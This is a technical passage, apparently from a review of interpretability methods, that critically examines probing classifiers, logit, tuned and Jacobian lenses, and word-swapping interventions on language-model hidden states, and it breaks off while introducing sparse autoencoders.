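A probe could score well because of what it learned in its own training, with little help from what the network computed. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this with ELMo, an older language model that is not a transformer. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. For comparison, they also gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. Because these tags are unrelated to grammar, a probe can only get them right by recognising the word and remembering its tag.

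Hewitt and Liang called predicting the random tags a control task, and defined selectivity as accuracy on the real tags minus accuracy on the random ones.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Non-linear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Non-linear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes are about equally accurate on the real tags. But the large non-linear probe does nearly as well on meaningless tags, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo encodes grammar. Dropout, the most popular way of constraining such probes, did not reliably make them more selective. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity may be easier to read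 from the first layer.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption behind these controls. Its method, which gets the tags by prompting the network, scored 74.48% on random tags. That would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments had suggested the opposite. Each random tag depends only on the word, and the hidden state encodes the word, so random tags can be decoded from the state in the same sense as real ones, which might explain the conflict.

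### How much information, or how easy to extract

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the distinction between a probe that finds a property and one that learns the task. If the question is how much information the states carry about the property, they argue, researchers should use the best probe they can build, however complex. Their reason is the bound that lets a good probe guarantee some mutual information:

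I(Z; h) ≥ H(Z) − H_q(Z | h)

Here H_q is the probe's cross-entropy, the average of −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct label. If there are four equally common sports, the label has 2 bits of entropy. A probe cross-entropy of 0.5 bits then means that the states carry at least 1.5 bits about the sport, while a weaker probe's cross-entropy of 1.2 bits means only that they carry at least 0.8. The bound still holds when the probe is restricted, but it is looser.

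This argument has an uncomfortable consequence for probing. By the data-processing inequality, the hidden states can't carry more information about the property than the sentence does, so the total amount says nothing about what the network has achieved. Pimentel and colleagues therefore compare the state with a reduced version of itself, c(h), and measure the gain:

G = I(Z; h) − I(Z; c(h))

The control function c keeps a word's identity and discards its context. BERT's states gave a higher estimate of the information about part of speech than the word alone in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations between words, BERT did better in all eleven, but by at most 12%. Most words have one usual part of speech, so 97% accuracy at predicting it is less impressive than it sounds.

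Most researchers who use probes want to know how easily a property can be extracted. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring this by the number of bits a sender needs to transmit the labels to a receiver when both have the hidden states. In the version that Zhu and colleagues describe, the first few labels take log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of classes. Both sides then train a probe on those labels, so the next batch takes only as many bits as the probe's cross-entropy on it, and they repeat this for each later batch. The message is short if the probe can find a rule from a few examples. Random tags need a long message because the probe has to learn them one word at a time.

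After the rescaling step, attention heads and MLPs both start by applying linear maps to the hidden state, so a later layer could in principle compute whatever a linear probe computes. This is a good reason to prefer linear probes, but it doesn't show that any later layer actually performs the same computation.

### Properties the network does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether networks encode properties that are useless for their task. They trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help. Probes still recovered tense from one of these networks with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for the same network trained on mixed tenses and 50% for guessing. The probe's test sentences used different verbs from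 its training sentences, so memorised words don't explain the result.

Much of this information came from the word embeddings, which had already been trained on other text. With randomly initialized embeddings, the probe's accuracy fell to about 63%, but it was still almost the same whether or not the task had required tense.

Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task in which it is clear what information the network needs. The network received two strings of a's and b's and had to say whether they began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a "c" after the first letter in a random half of the strings, which did not affect the answer. A probe detected the "c" with accuracy well above chance. Across networks ranging from 600 units down to 10, the probe did worse as size decreased, while accuracy on the main task stayed about the same. So networks with more capacity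 than a task requires seem to keep information that the task doesn't need.

None of these networks was a transformer. Language models also differ from them in having to predict all kinds of text, and almost any property of a text will help with some prediction. The result shows that a classifier can decode a property that the network doesn't use, but it doesn't show how often this happens in large models.

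### A probe that uses the wrong feature

Even if the network encodes the sport, the probe may rely on a different feature. This can obviously happen when that feature improves the probe's accuracy, but Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that it can happen even without any gain in accuracy.

Their proof concerns classifiers that place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Logistic regression, a standard way to fit a linear probe, approaches the same solution if one trains it long enough on data that a straight boundary can separate. Suppose each hidden state consists of two numbers, the first for sport and the second for city, and the training set contains four athletes:

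- a basketball player from Chicago at (1, 1)
- a basketball player from elsewhere at (3, −1)
- a tennis player from elsewhere at (−1, −1)
- a tennis player from Chicago at (−3, 1)

The first number alone separates the sports, so a probe with weights (1, 0) classifies all four athletes correctly, with the nearest at a distance of 1 from its boundary. A probe with weights (1, 1) also classifies them correctly, but all four are at a distance of √2, or about 1.41. That is the largest possible distance, so training selects the weights (1, 1). The resulting probe gives city as much weight as sport, although the two are uncorrelated on this list, and it would misclassify a basketball player at (1, −2).

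The probe gives weight to city because city helps it classify the two athletes nearest the boundary. Kumar and colleagues show that a probe will use any other feature that separates the classes among the examples closest to the ideal boundary. Deleting the probe's direction from the hidden state therefore removes some of the information about city along with the information about sport.

### What current practice has kept

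Random labels are still a routine check. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) uses selectivity to measure how decodable twelve properties are in the open Pythia models, at 19 points during training. Barez and colleagues also present this check as the baseline for probes, and write that high selectivity indicates that the state genuinely encodes the property. I(Z; h) may well be high in that case, but random labels control only for memorisation, so a probe that reads the city instead of the sport would also have high selectivity.

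Researchers design controls for other information a probe might be using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which states from a written chain of reasoning will lead to the right answer when copied into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. To control for this, the paper trains other probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. It measures performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is guessing. The real probes beat the control probes in all 50 cases, by 0.284 on average in one model and 0.263 in another.

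*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) shows how demanding such controls can become. Braun wanted to detect benchmark contamination, where a model's training data included the test questions. If the model has stored these questions, a probe might separate their hidden states from those of similar new questions, but it could also use any difference in wording. An earlier probe reached an AUROC of 0.698 on a dataset where the texts the model had seen were older than the unseen ones. It reached only 0.540 and 0.519 on models whose seen and unseen questions came from the same datasets.

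Braun requires two controls. One repeats the whole procedure with random labels, which should find nothing. The other builds the strongest possible classifier from surface differences between the two sets of questions, including differences in length, punctuation, character sequences, average word embeddings, and the probability an unrelated model assigns to their words.

Subtracting the surface classifier's accuracy from the probe's is an unreliable test for contamination. When Braun tried it on simulated data with no contamination, it gave a false alarm in 3% of runs when the surface classifier had 96 features, and in 99% when it had 1,200. With more features and the same number of examples, the surface classifier became less accurate, which made the probe look better. Braun then tested how the probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer, correcting for changes that surface differences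 alone would cause. On real models, this correction was noisier than the chance variation it was supposed to be tested against. One result's p-value rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745 when Braun included that noise, and Braun reached no verdict on whether contamination leaves a readable trace.

### Predicting the network's own answer

Researchers also train probes to predict what the network is about to do. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) uses linear probes on multiple-choice science questions. The probes test whether the hidden states encode which options are correct while the network is still processing them, and whether the states encode the winning option and its letter before the network answers.

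Such a probe can succeed even when the network's output is not yet determined. If all the prompts have the form "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", with different athletes, a probe on the state at the athlete's name could predict the answer almost perfectly, although that state does not depend on the words "plays the sport of", which come later.

Even at later token positions, a probe's success at a given layer doesn't show that the model has decided on its answer by then. If the model always picks the most likely token, the input embeddings already determine the answer. A linear probe that starts to succeed at layer 15 therefore only shows that the answer has become easy to extract by that layer, and later layers could still change it. Calling this a decision would require at least some evidence that changing the part of the state that the probe reads changes the answer.

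On easy questions, a probe that seems to predict the network's choice may only be identifying the correct option, because the network usually picks that option. The probe should therefore be tested on questions the network gets wrong, where the network's choice differs from the correct option.

### Correctness and difficulty

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained probes to predict whether a model's answer would be correct. They took the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. Their probe needs no iterative training. It is the difference between the average state before correct answers and the average state before incorrect ones:

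w = μ_true − μ_false, score(h) = (h − μ)ᵀ w / ‖w‖

where μ is the midpoint between the two averages. They computed w from trivia questions for each of six open models and compared it with classifiers that saw only a general-purpose embedding of the question. On new trivia questions, the best of these classifiers did slightly better than the probe. On other kinds of questions, the probe beat the best baseline by the following margins, in hundredths of AUROC:

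- 5–18 for the country a city belongs to
- 10–22 for birth years
- 4–15 for Olympic medals
- 28–39 for simple sums

On GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, no method predicted success well.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the states contain a signal of the model's own competence. Their evidence is probably the best of its kind, but the probe may only be detecting how familiar a name is. Obscure villages and minor politicians are difficult for every model, so a direction that tracks familiarity would transfer from one factual dataset to another. It is less clear why such a direction would transfer to arithmetic. One could test this explanation by checking whether the probe predicts its own model's mistakes better than those of other models.

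*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) compares probes that predict how hard a question is for humans with probes that predict how often the model succeeds. The probes beat baselines that used the question's words or length, and human difficulty was easier to decode. For the open model GPT-OSS, predictions of the model's success got worse the more it reasoned before answering, which happens after the probe reads the hidden state. The paper argues that the success probe tracks a model-specific notion of difficulty, separate from human difficulty.

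Some test sets make it hard to tell whether a probe detects correctness or a feature of the question that correlates with it. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) points out that if a set combines easy questions about older events with questions about events after the model's training data ends, a probe can predict correctness by detecting a mention of 2025. The paper adds obscure older questions that the model gets wrong, and also tests the probe on older questions alone. It counts only the probe's gain in accuracy over a classifier given the prompt's year, topic, length and keywords.

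Difficulty remains a problem once the model has started to reason. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.84 after only four tokens of reasoning, which sounds as if the model knew almost immediately how things would turn out. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, shows why one can't conclude this from such a number. AUROC compares pairs of one successful and one failed attempt, so we can split it by whether both attempts are at the same problem:

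AUROC_pooled = λ AUROC_within + (1 − λ) AUROC_between

Here λ is the share of pairs that come from the same problem. With one attempt per problem, λ is zero, so the score depends only on comparisons between different problems.

For example, a test set might be half easy problems, with a 90% success rate, and half hard problems, with a 10% success rate. A predictor that uses only this difficulty label, and no information about the particular attempt, ranks the success above the failure in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of pairs of one success and one failure. In another 18%, the two problems are equally hard, so it gives both attempts the same score, which counts as half. Its AUROC is therefore 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90.

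Bulut reconstructed a published result of this kind from public data with several attempts per problem. After four tokens, the AUROC was 0.849 when pooled across problems but 0.496 within problems. On 192,000 answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, a measure of difficulty that ignored the attempt itself had an AUROC of 0.873. In a separate test on two small models, with the analysis fixed in advance, early signals from the run raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.85. The confidence interval for the change was −0.054 to +0.167, and with only 17 problems, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

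*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found some evidence that a signal of correctness remains when the question stays the same. It tested logic questions on Ouro, a model that runs its layers several times. Leaving difficulty out of the baseline had made the probe's improvement look about three times as large. The test was inconclusive on a second version of the model, where the probe scored the correct attempt higher in 57% of 102 pairs. A language model fine-tuned to read Ouro's visible reasoning also predicted correctness about as well as the probe. If a reader can tell from the text that an attempt is going wrong, the probe's success is not evidence that the hidden states contain information missing from the text.

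*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found something similar when models had to write out conclusions. Ten simple features of the visible answer, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for the hidden states. When the models failed, they mostly wrote fragments, which are easy to recognize from the text. Before the answer was written, four measures of difficulty predicted correctness better than every probe on new data. A probe can lose to a small baseline even if the hidden states encode everything the baseline uses, because ten weights are much easier to estimate than thousands, as Braun's simulations also suggest.

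Even if the prediction succeeds under these controls, we can say that a model knows it is right only if it also uses the signal, for instance to determine when to check its work or answer "I don't know." Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that models tended to give that answer when the probe's score was low. But an obscure name could cause both the low score and the answer, without either affecting the other.

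### The case for probes

The case for probes is that they need little computation and can rule out hypotheses. Once they had the hidden states, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues computed their direction in under three minutes on an ordinary processor, and 160 examples were enough for good results. The direction transferred from trivia to birth years, which rules out explanations that depend on how the trivia questions were worded. It failed on GSM8K, which is evidence against a single direction that predicts success on every task. A researcher can run such tests at every layer and many positions, then limit the slower experiments, which change hidden states, to the places where the probe succeeded.

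It is less certain how well probes identify the parts of a network that matter. *Probing Classifiers* describes two relevant studies. Lovering and colleagues found that networks tended to make predictions consistent with a property when that property was easy to extract. Tamkin and colleagues randomised the weights of individual layers before fine-tuning, and found that the layers where probes did best were not always the ones that mattered.

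## Reading hidden states as words from the model's vocabulary

A probe can only find the property its labels describe, so finding "Chicago" in a hidden state requires labels for "Chicago". A lens instead uses candidate labels already in the network, since the unembedding has one row for every token in the vocabulary. It uses those rows to turn an intermediate hidden state into a ranked list of words. The three main lenses differ in what they do to the state before applying the unembedding.

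### The logit lens

The simplest option is to do nothing to the state. The logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, applies the unembedding W_U directly to the state after layer ℓ:

logits_ℓ = W_U h_ℓ

Reading a hidden state as words from the vocabulary gives the scores that the network would output if it skipped its remaining layers. Barez and colleagues give the example of a twelve-layer model that reads the sequence A B C A B. The token C might enter the top 20 at layer 6 and reach first place by the last layer.

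The residual stream provides some justification for this. The final state is h_ℓ plus everything that later layers add, so if we again ignore the rescaling step,

W_U h_final = W_U h_ℓ + W_U (everything added after layer ℓ)

At the last position of the prompt, the logit lens gives the part of each final logit that has accumulated by layer ℓ. However, a later layer can read information from one direction and write its result in another. Suppose a middle layer marks basketball players with a direction v, and a later MLP responds to v by adding u, the row of the unembedding for "basketball". If u and v are at right angles, v adds nothing to the score for "basketball" at the middle layer, even though it later leads the model to that answer. The logit lens works only to the extent that a layer already uses the same directions as the output.

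### The tuned lens

The tuned lens, by Belrose and colleagues, tries to correct this mismatch with a separate map for each layer:

logits_ℓ = W_U (W_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

Researchers train W_ℓ and b_ℓ to minimise the KL divergence, KL(p_final ‖ p_ℓ), averaged over a large body of text. It measures how far the lens's probabilities are from the network's final probabilities, and is zero when the two are identical.

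The tuned lens is in effect a probe with one class per token, trained to match the network's own predictions. Its top word is the best guess about the next output that a map of this form can make from the state. It also shares the weaknesses of probes. In the earlier example, the network copies its answer from a, the number for basketball, while b, the number for Chicago, is only correlated with a. If a and b are at different positions, a tuned lens whose input contains only b will still learn to use b, and will rank "basketball" highly for names that merely suggest Chicago.

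### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a lens that measures effects on the output. For each layer, they compute the average Jacobian

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

and read a state with

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

where norm is the network's usual rescaling step. The average runs over the positions t of the state, all final states at the same or later positions t′, and 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ is the identity matrix.

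In the example with u and v, the derivative maps v to u, so the Jacobian lens can find "basketball" in the middle layer. In the example with a and b, the derivative of the output with respect to b is zero, so the correlation does not affect the lens.

Averaging the derivative over many contexts separates the words a hidden state could make the network output from the state's effect in one prompt. For the single prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the derivative would mainly reflect the sport. The average should preserve any direction that makes a word more likely in many contexts, so the list of words at "Jordan" could include both "basketball" and "Chicago".

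| Lens | Map before the unembedding | How researchers obtain it | What a high-ranked word means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | None | Nothing to fit | The state already points towards the word's row in the unembedding |
| Tuned | W_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ | Train it to match the network's output | The network will probably output the word next |
| Jacobian | J_ℓ h_ℓ | Average derivatives over many prompts | Adding more of this state would tend to make the word likelier, now or later |

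Barez and colleagues call the logit and tuned lenses correlational, and write that the Jacobian lens is meant to show what the model is computing. The formula supports a weaker claim, because J_ℓ describes the average effect of small changes, while the lens applies it to a whole state in one particular context. A word can therefore rank first even if the state has no effect on the model's output for that prompt. The two kinds of lens are also less distinct than this description suggests, since under certain Gaussian assumptions an average derivative equals a regression slope.

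### Finding steps that the network never says

Gurnee and colleagues ran most of their tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic language model, and give depth as a percentage of the way through its layers. On one prompt, the model has to identify Mars before it can answer "red". The Jacobian lens returned "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also returned "Mars" and "red", but before 58% depth it produced fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens returned "red" from 38% depth onward.

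Gurnee and colleagues describe this as a tendency of the tuned lens to "skip ahead" to the output. In some layers the lens does list intermediate words like "Mars", but it ranks likely outputs highest. This is expected, because training penalises the lens for ranking "Mars" above "red" whenever the network goes on to output "red".

To compare the lenses quantitatively, they built six sets of prompts in which the model must work out a known word that appears in neither the prompt nor the output. They then measured how often each lens ranked this word among its top k words at any layer, and combined the results across values of k into one score. The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for multi-step facts and word associations, and substantial for multilingual prompts, order of operations, poetry and typos. The tuned lens came last, and found almost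 none of the words in the association and poetry prompts.

Those two sets put the tuned lens at a particular disadvantage because the next token at the tested position is a full stop or a line break, so a lens that predicts it correctly will list punctuation. The tuned lens is trained to match the network's output, and at that task it was the best of the three at every depth and the Jacobian lens was the worst. But in the first third of the network, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came entirely from b_ℓ, which is the same for every prompt.

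In another test, Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". At the token "ook" in "crookedly", the Jacobian lens returned "arithmetic" and "math", then "nine", and in later layers "seven". In the last few layers it returned "edly", the next token of the copied sentence. Across many such trials, the target word almost never appeared if the prompt gave no instruction about it. It appeared fairly often when the prompt said to think about it, and less often, but still sometimes, when the prompt said to ignore it.

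This fits Nanda's argument that intermediate results like the 7 in (3 + 4) × 2 should be present in the residual stream. But the copied sentence doesn't depend on the calculation, so the experiment only shows that "nine" and "seven" are decodable. The larger model Opus 4.5 was given a prompt that does require the intermediate results, "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =". There, 21 reached the top of the list at around 71% depth, 42 about eight percentage points later, and the answer, 49, only in the final layers. Gurnee and colleagues also patched in states from other runs and found that the values affected the computation at the same depths where the lens had shown them.

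### Swapping one word for another

To test whether the network uses a word that the lens finds, Gurnee and colleagues exchange it for another inside the hidden state. Each word has a lens vector, which is its row of W_U J_ℓ. If v_s and v_t are the vectors for the old and the new word, V = [v_s v_t], and V† is the pseudoinverse of V, then

c = V†h and h_patched = h + V(σ(c) − c)

The two entries of c give the amount of each vector in the state, and σ swaps them. A state with 5 units of "Soccer" and 1 of "Rugby" ends up with 1 unit of "Soccer" and 5 of "Rugby". The part of the state at right angles to both vectors doesn't change.

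Researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens listed "Soccer", and the model answered "Soccer". When they replaced "Soccer" with "Rugby" in the hidden states at every position, the model answered "Rugby". Similar swaps in fourteen categories, such as countries and animals, reliably moved the new word towards the top of the model's ranked outputs.

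This result alone is weak evidence that the network stores its choice in that direction. The vector for "Rugby" is constructed to make "Rugby" more likely, so adding it just before the answer should change the answer even if the network stores its choice elsewhere. A second experiment by Gurnee and colleagues is more informative. They added the vector for "lightning" to the states at the user's message, which asked the model to report any thought that someone had implanted. The model named lightning when it had to identify the thought, but did not say the word earlier in its reply. It also reported the right word in most trials with other words.

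Another direction that encodes the same concept might work just as well, so they also built concept vectors without using the lens. For each concept, they took the state just before the model's reply to "Tell me about {concept}" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They approximated this vector by a sum of 16 lens vectors with positive weights, and treated the remainder as a separate component. The lens component accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the concept vector's variance. They then repeated the swaps, with every vector rescaled to the same length, and counted how often the new word reached the model's top five outputs:

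- 88% with pure lens vectors
- 59% with the lens component of the concept vector
- 5% with the remainder

The remainder had no effect when they also held the relevant lens coordinates at their original values throughout the network. So the small effect it had otherwise seems to have passed through those coordinates.

The experiment rescales the lens component and the remainder to equal length, so it does not measure how much each contributes at its natural size. With 6.5% of the variance, the lens component is naturally about a quarter as long as the whole vector, and the remainder is nearly four times as long as the lens component. Length is probably not the whole explanation, though, because in the experiment with implanted thoughts, the remainder produced few reports even when it was several times stronger.

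Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of states that can be built from a few lens vectors, usually at most 25, with positive weights. Without a limit, a sum of lens vectors could typically reproduce any state, because the vocabulary has more words than a hidden state has numbers. The J-space component never accounted for more than 10% of the variance of ordinary states. Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the "global workspace" of one theory of consciousness, but take no position on whether language models have experiences.

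### Swaps in the middle of an inference

The swaps are better evidence when the new word is not the expected answer. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider", which the model never outputs. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant", the top output changed from "8" to "6". The vector for "ant" represents a tendency to output "ant", so later layers must have used it to compute the number.

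Swapping the intermediate words took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that the vector for "ant" already contains some of the vector for "6". If it did, swapping the animals should take effect at the same depth as swapping the numbers.

The test used 50 factual questions with one unspoken step. The swap moved the expected new answer to the top in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In the failed trials, the model may still have taken the step but stored the intermediate concept in a direction that no single lens vector matches.

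A similar swap changed the model's plan for a rhyme. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", Sonnet 4.5 continued with "Prepared to face the coming fight", and the lens already showed "fight" at the start of this second line. After the swap from "fight" to "light", the line ended in "morning light". The word before the rhyme also changed, from "coming" to "morning", which would be hard to explain if the swap had only replaced the last word.

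As with the concept vectors, Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the lens directions mattered more than other directions. They built a probe for each intermediate concept by averaging the states from prompts that imply it in different ways, then subtracting the average over all the concepts. The lens component typically accounted for 10–15% of the probe's variance. Over 90 prompts, swapping this component produced the expected answer in 61% of trials, about the same as swapping pure lens vectors (60%). Swapping the remainder produced it in 28% of trials, but only 6% when they held the concept's lens coordinates fixed. The remainder matters more here than it did for naming a concept, but again most of its effect depends on later changes in the lens coordinates.

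Another experiment tested whether different computations use the same vector. Swapping "France" for "China" in the hidden state changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to the ones for China. In a larger test with countries, months, animals and number words, the same kind of swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials. Doubling its strength raised this to 101. The swap worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Failures were concentrated in cases where the original word was only weakly present in the state.

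### Unused words and missing numbers

A word can appear in the readout without affecting what the model does. Gurnee and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the hidden states across the tokens of the question. This changed the model's answer to "French" when the task was to identify the passage's language, and from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when the task was to name a famous author in that language. But when the task was to continue the passage, the model kept writing in Spanish. "Spanish" had appeared in the lens readout about equally often in each of these tasks.

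The model must have used some information about the language to continue in Spanish, but apparently not the part that the swap changed. The swap covered the tokens of the question, so the model may have taken this information from the states at the passage itself. Gurnee and colleagues favour a different explanation, that routine tasks like continuing a text don't depend on the J-space. Either way, we can read "Spanish" off a state without knowing whether that reading explains the output.

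The opposite error also occurs. When Sonnet 4.5 continues a text with lines of a fixed width, it breaks them at about the right column, so it must keep track of their length. Yet the lens found no numbers during this task, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the model was asked how long a line was, the lens found numbers at twenty positions in one example, and the swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The experiment covered eleven passages. A researcher who applied the lens only during the continuation might have concluded that the model wasn't tracking line length.

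Removing many lens directions at once showed a similar division between tasks. At each position, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest directions, except those for words the model was likely to output next. Over the widest range of layers, this reduced accuracy to near zero on the questions with an unspoken step but had almost no effect on sentiment classification or on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems fell much less when the model could write out its reasoning, perhaps because the text then held the intermediate results.

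### A few position pairs dominate the average

The definition of the Jacobian lens gives every pair of an earlier and a later position equal weight, but some pairs have much larger derivatives than others. Yan and colleagues measured the strength of each pair in Qwen3-8B by

E_ℓ(t, t′) = ‖∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t‖²

A small fraction of the pairs accounted for most of the total, which became more concentrated in later layers. In some of the strong pairs, t and t′ were the same or close together, so the state mainly affected the output at or near its own position. The other strong pairs involved a few special positions that influenced many later ones or received influence from many earlier ones.

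Yan and colleagues then built lenses from selected pairs only. On the same six kinds of task, they counted the combinations of layer and position at which a known intermediate word appeared in the top ten. The averages were:

| Pairs used | Average count |
|---|---|
| All | 18.71 |
| Strongest 20% | 22.14 |
| Strongest 10% | 22.00 |
| Strongest 1% | 16.45 |
| Only pairs with t = t′ | 17.07 |
| All except pairs with t = t′ | 15.02 |

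The lens that used only a state's effect at its own position found about 91% as many intermediate words as the full lens. So although the definition includes everything the model might say later, averaging over later positions contributes fairly little to this result. In a similar comparison on Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues also found that the choice of later positions made little difference.

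Using only the strongest pairs seems to reduce noise, but the evidence is limited. With the strongest 20% of pairs, the count rose most on the multilingual prompts, from 40.07 to 48.40, but fell slightly on the multi-step questions, from 16.58 to 16.35. The measure also counts the places where a lens finds the right word without subtracting for wrong words it lists elsewhere. Yan and colleagues did not test whether the filtered directions have stronger effects on the output.

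### What a list of single words leaves out

Each entry in a lens readout is one token. The lens can return "prompt" and "injection" separately, but a person has to recognise that they belong together as the name of an attack. Barez and colleagues give the example of "photoperiodism", for which the lens might return only "photo". The list also has no grammar, so a reader who sees "spider", "legs" and "eight" cannot tell from the list which concept is a property of which. Gurnee and colleagues propose ways to extend the lens to longer phrases, and expect others to improve on them.

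In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the readouts are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers lack content that the model could put into words or the averaged Jacobian is too crude to find it. The large approximation errors that Yan and colleagues measured in early layers support the second possibility, at least for Qwen3-8B.

Readable words can also be misleading. When Sonnet 4.5 had processed only "shark" in a list of animals, the lens also returned "whale", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean". With lists of 80 words from a single category, nearly the whole list appeared in the readout by the time the model had processed the first few items. "Whale" may therefore indicate little more than that the state is related to the sea.

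A word that seems to express a reaction is even harder to interpret. Gurnee and colleagues told the model not to think about a concept while copying a sentence, and the concept usually appeared in the readout anyway. The word "damn" also appeared on 82% of these trials, but never when the model was told to think about the concept. They tentatively interpret "damn" as a sign that the model registers its failure to suppress the thought. But they acknowledge that the instruction alone could have produced the word, and they did not test whether the failure caused it.

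A more basic limitation is that the lens defines concepts by the words they make more likely. Ostrow and colleagues model the Jacobian in each context as the sum of two parts, one with directions that all contexts share and one with directions specific to that context. Averaging preserves the shared part, while the specific parts may cancel. Among the shared directions, the average gives more weight to those whose effects grow over many layers or persist over many tokens, though this weighting need not be strong, especially near the output. But a direction like the one for "not" in the earlier film reviews, which reverses the effect of another word, could be essential to an answer and still contribute little to the average. The lens can also miss a quantity that controls the output but that the model isn't about to name, such as the length of a line.

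### Results on other models

Gurnee and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Anthropic's own models, whose weights are not public, but other researchers have applied the lens to open models. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tested 19 language models from five families, with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. In 18 of them, adding a word's lens vector about halfway through the network made that word the top choice among 1,500 candidates for 92–100% of the words tested. In the other model, Qwen3-8B, this worked for only 52% of words at that depth, but for 98.7% when the vector was added 73% of the way through. The vectors also predicted the effects on other words fairly well, with an average rank correlation of 0.70, compared with at most 0.04 when the words were shuffled.

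This is good evidence that lens vectors affect output as the theory predicts in many models. Unlike the spider experiment, it doesn't test whether those models use the same vectors for unspoken steps.

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) found that the original recipe does not always transfer to models that run the same layers repeatedly. Treating all the repetitions as one long network and taking derivatives of its last state gave unusable readouts on both looped models studied. Derivatives of other states gave usable readouts, and interventions along the resulting word directions changed the models' answers as predicted. For such models, researchers have to choose which later state the lens should refer to, and this choice can determine whether the lens works.

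Nanda reports an independent replication of some of the findings on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B in his contribution to the commentary by Dehaene and colleagues. He also cautions that a concept passed between only two circuits may not use a shared direction, and this limitation applies to the lens too. It may explain why the lens misses line lengths during ordinary writing but detects them once a question requires the model to state them.

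## Sparse features and labels attached after the fact

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns to split hidden states into parts. Researchers work out afterwards what each part responds to, so an SAE doesn't need labels chosen in advance, as a probe does, or a fixed vocabulary, as a lens does.

### A dictionary for hidden states

The method assumes that each hidden state is a sum of a few directions from a very large set. The state at "Jordan" might combine directions for basketball, Chicago and male first names, while the directions for cheese and contract law contribute nothing. An SAE is trained to learn the whole set from examples. Barez and colleagues trace the idea to decades of earlier work on sparse coding.

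Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, describe the standard design. An encoder turns the hidden state h into a longer list f, and a decoder rebuilds the state from that list:

f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of f is a feature. Its direction is the matching column of W_dec, and its activation is how much of that direction the decoder adds. A feature fires when its activation is above zero. The SAE that Kim and colleagues studied has 16,384 features for the 3,584 numbers in a hidden state of the open model Gemma-2-9B. Typically, fewer than 1% of an SAE's features fire on any one input.

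Training minimises a loss with two terms, averaged over many hidden states:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|f_i|

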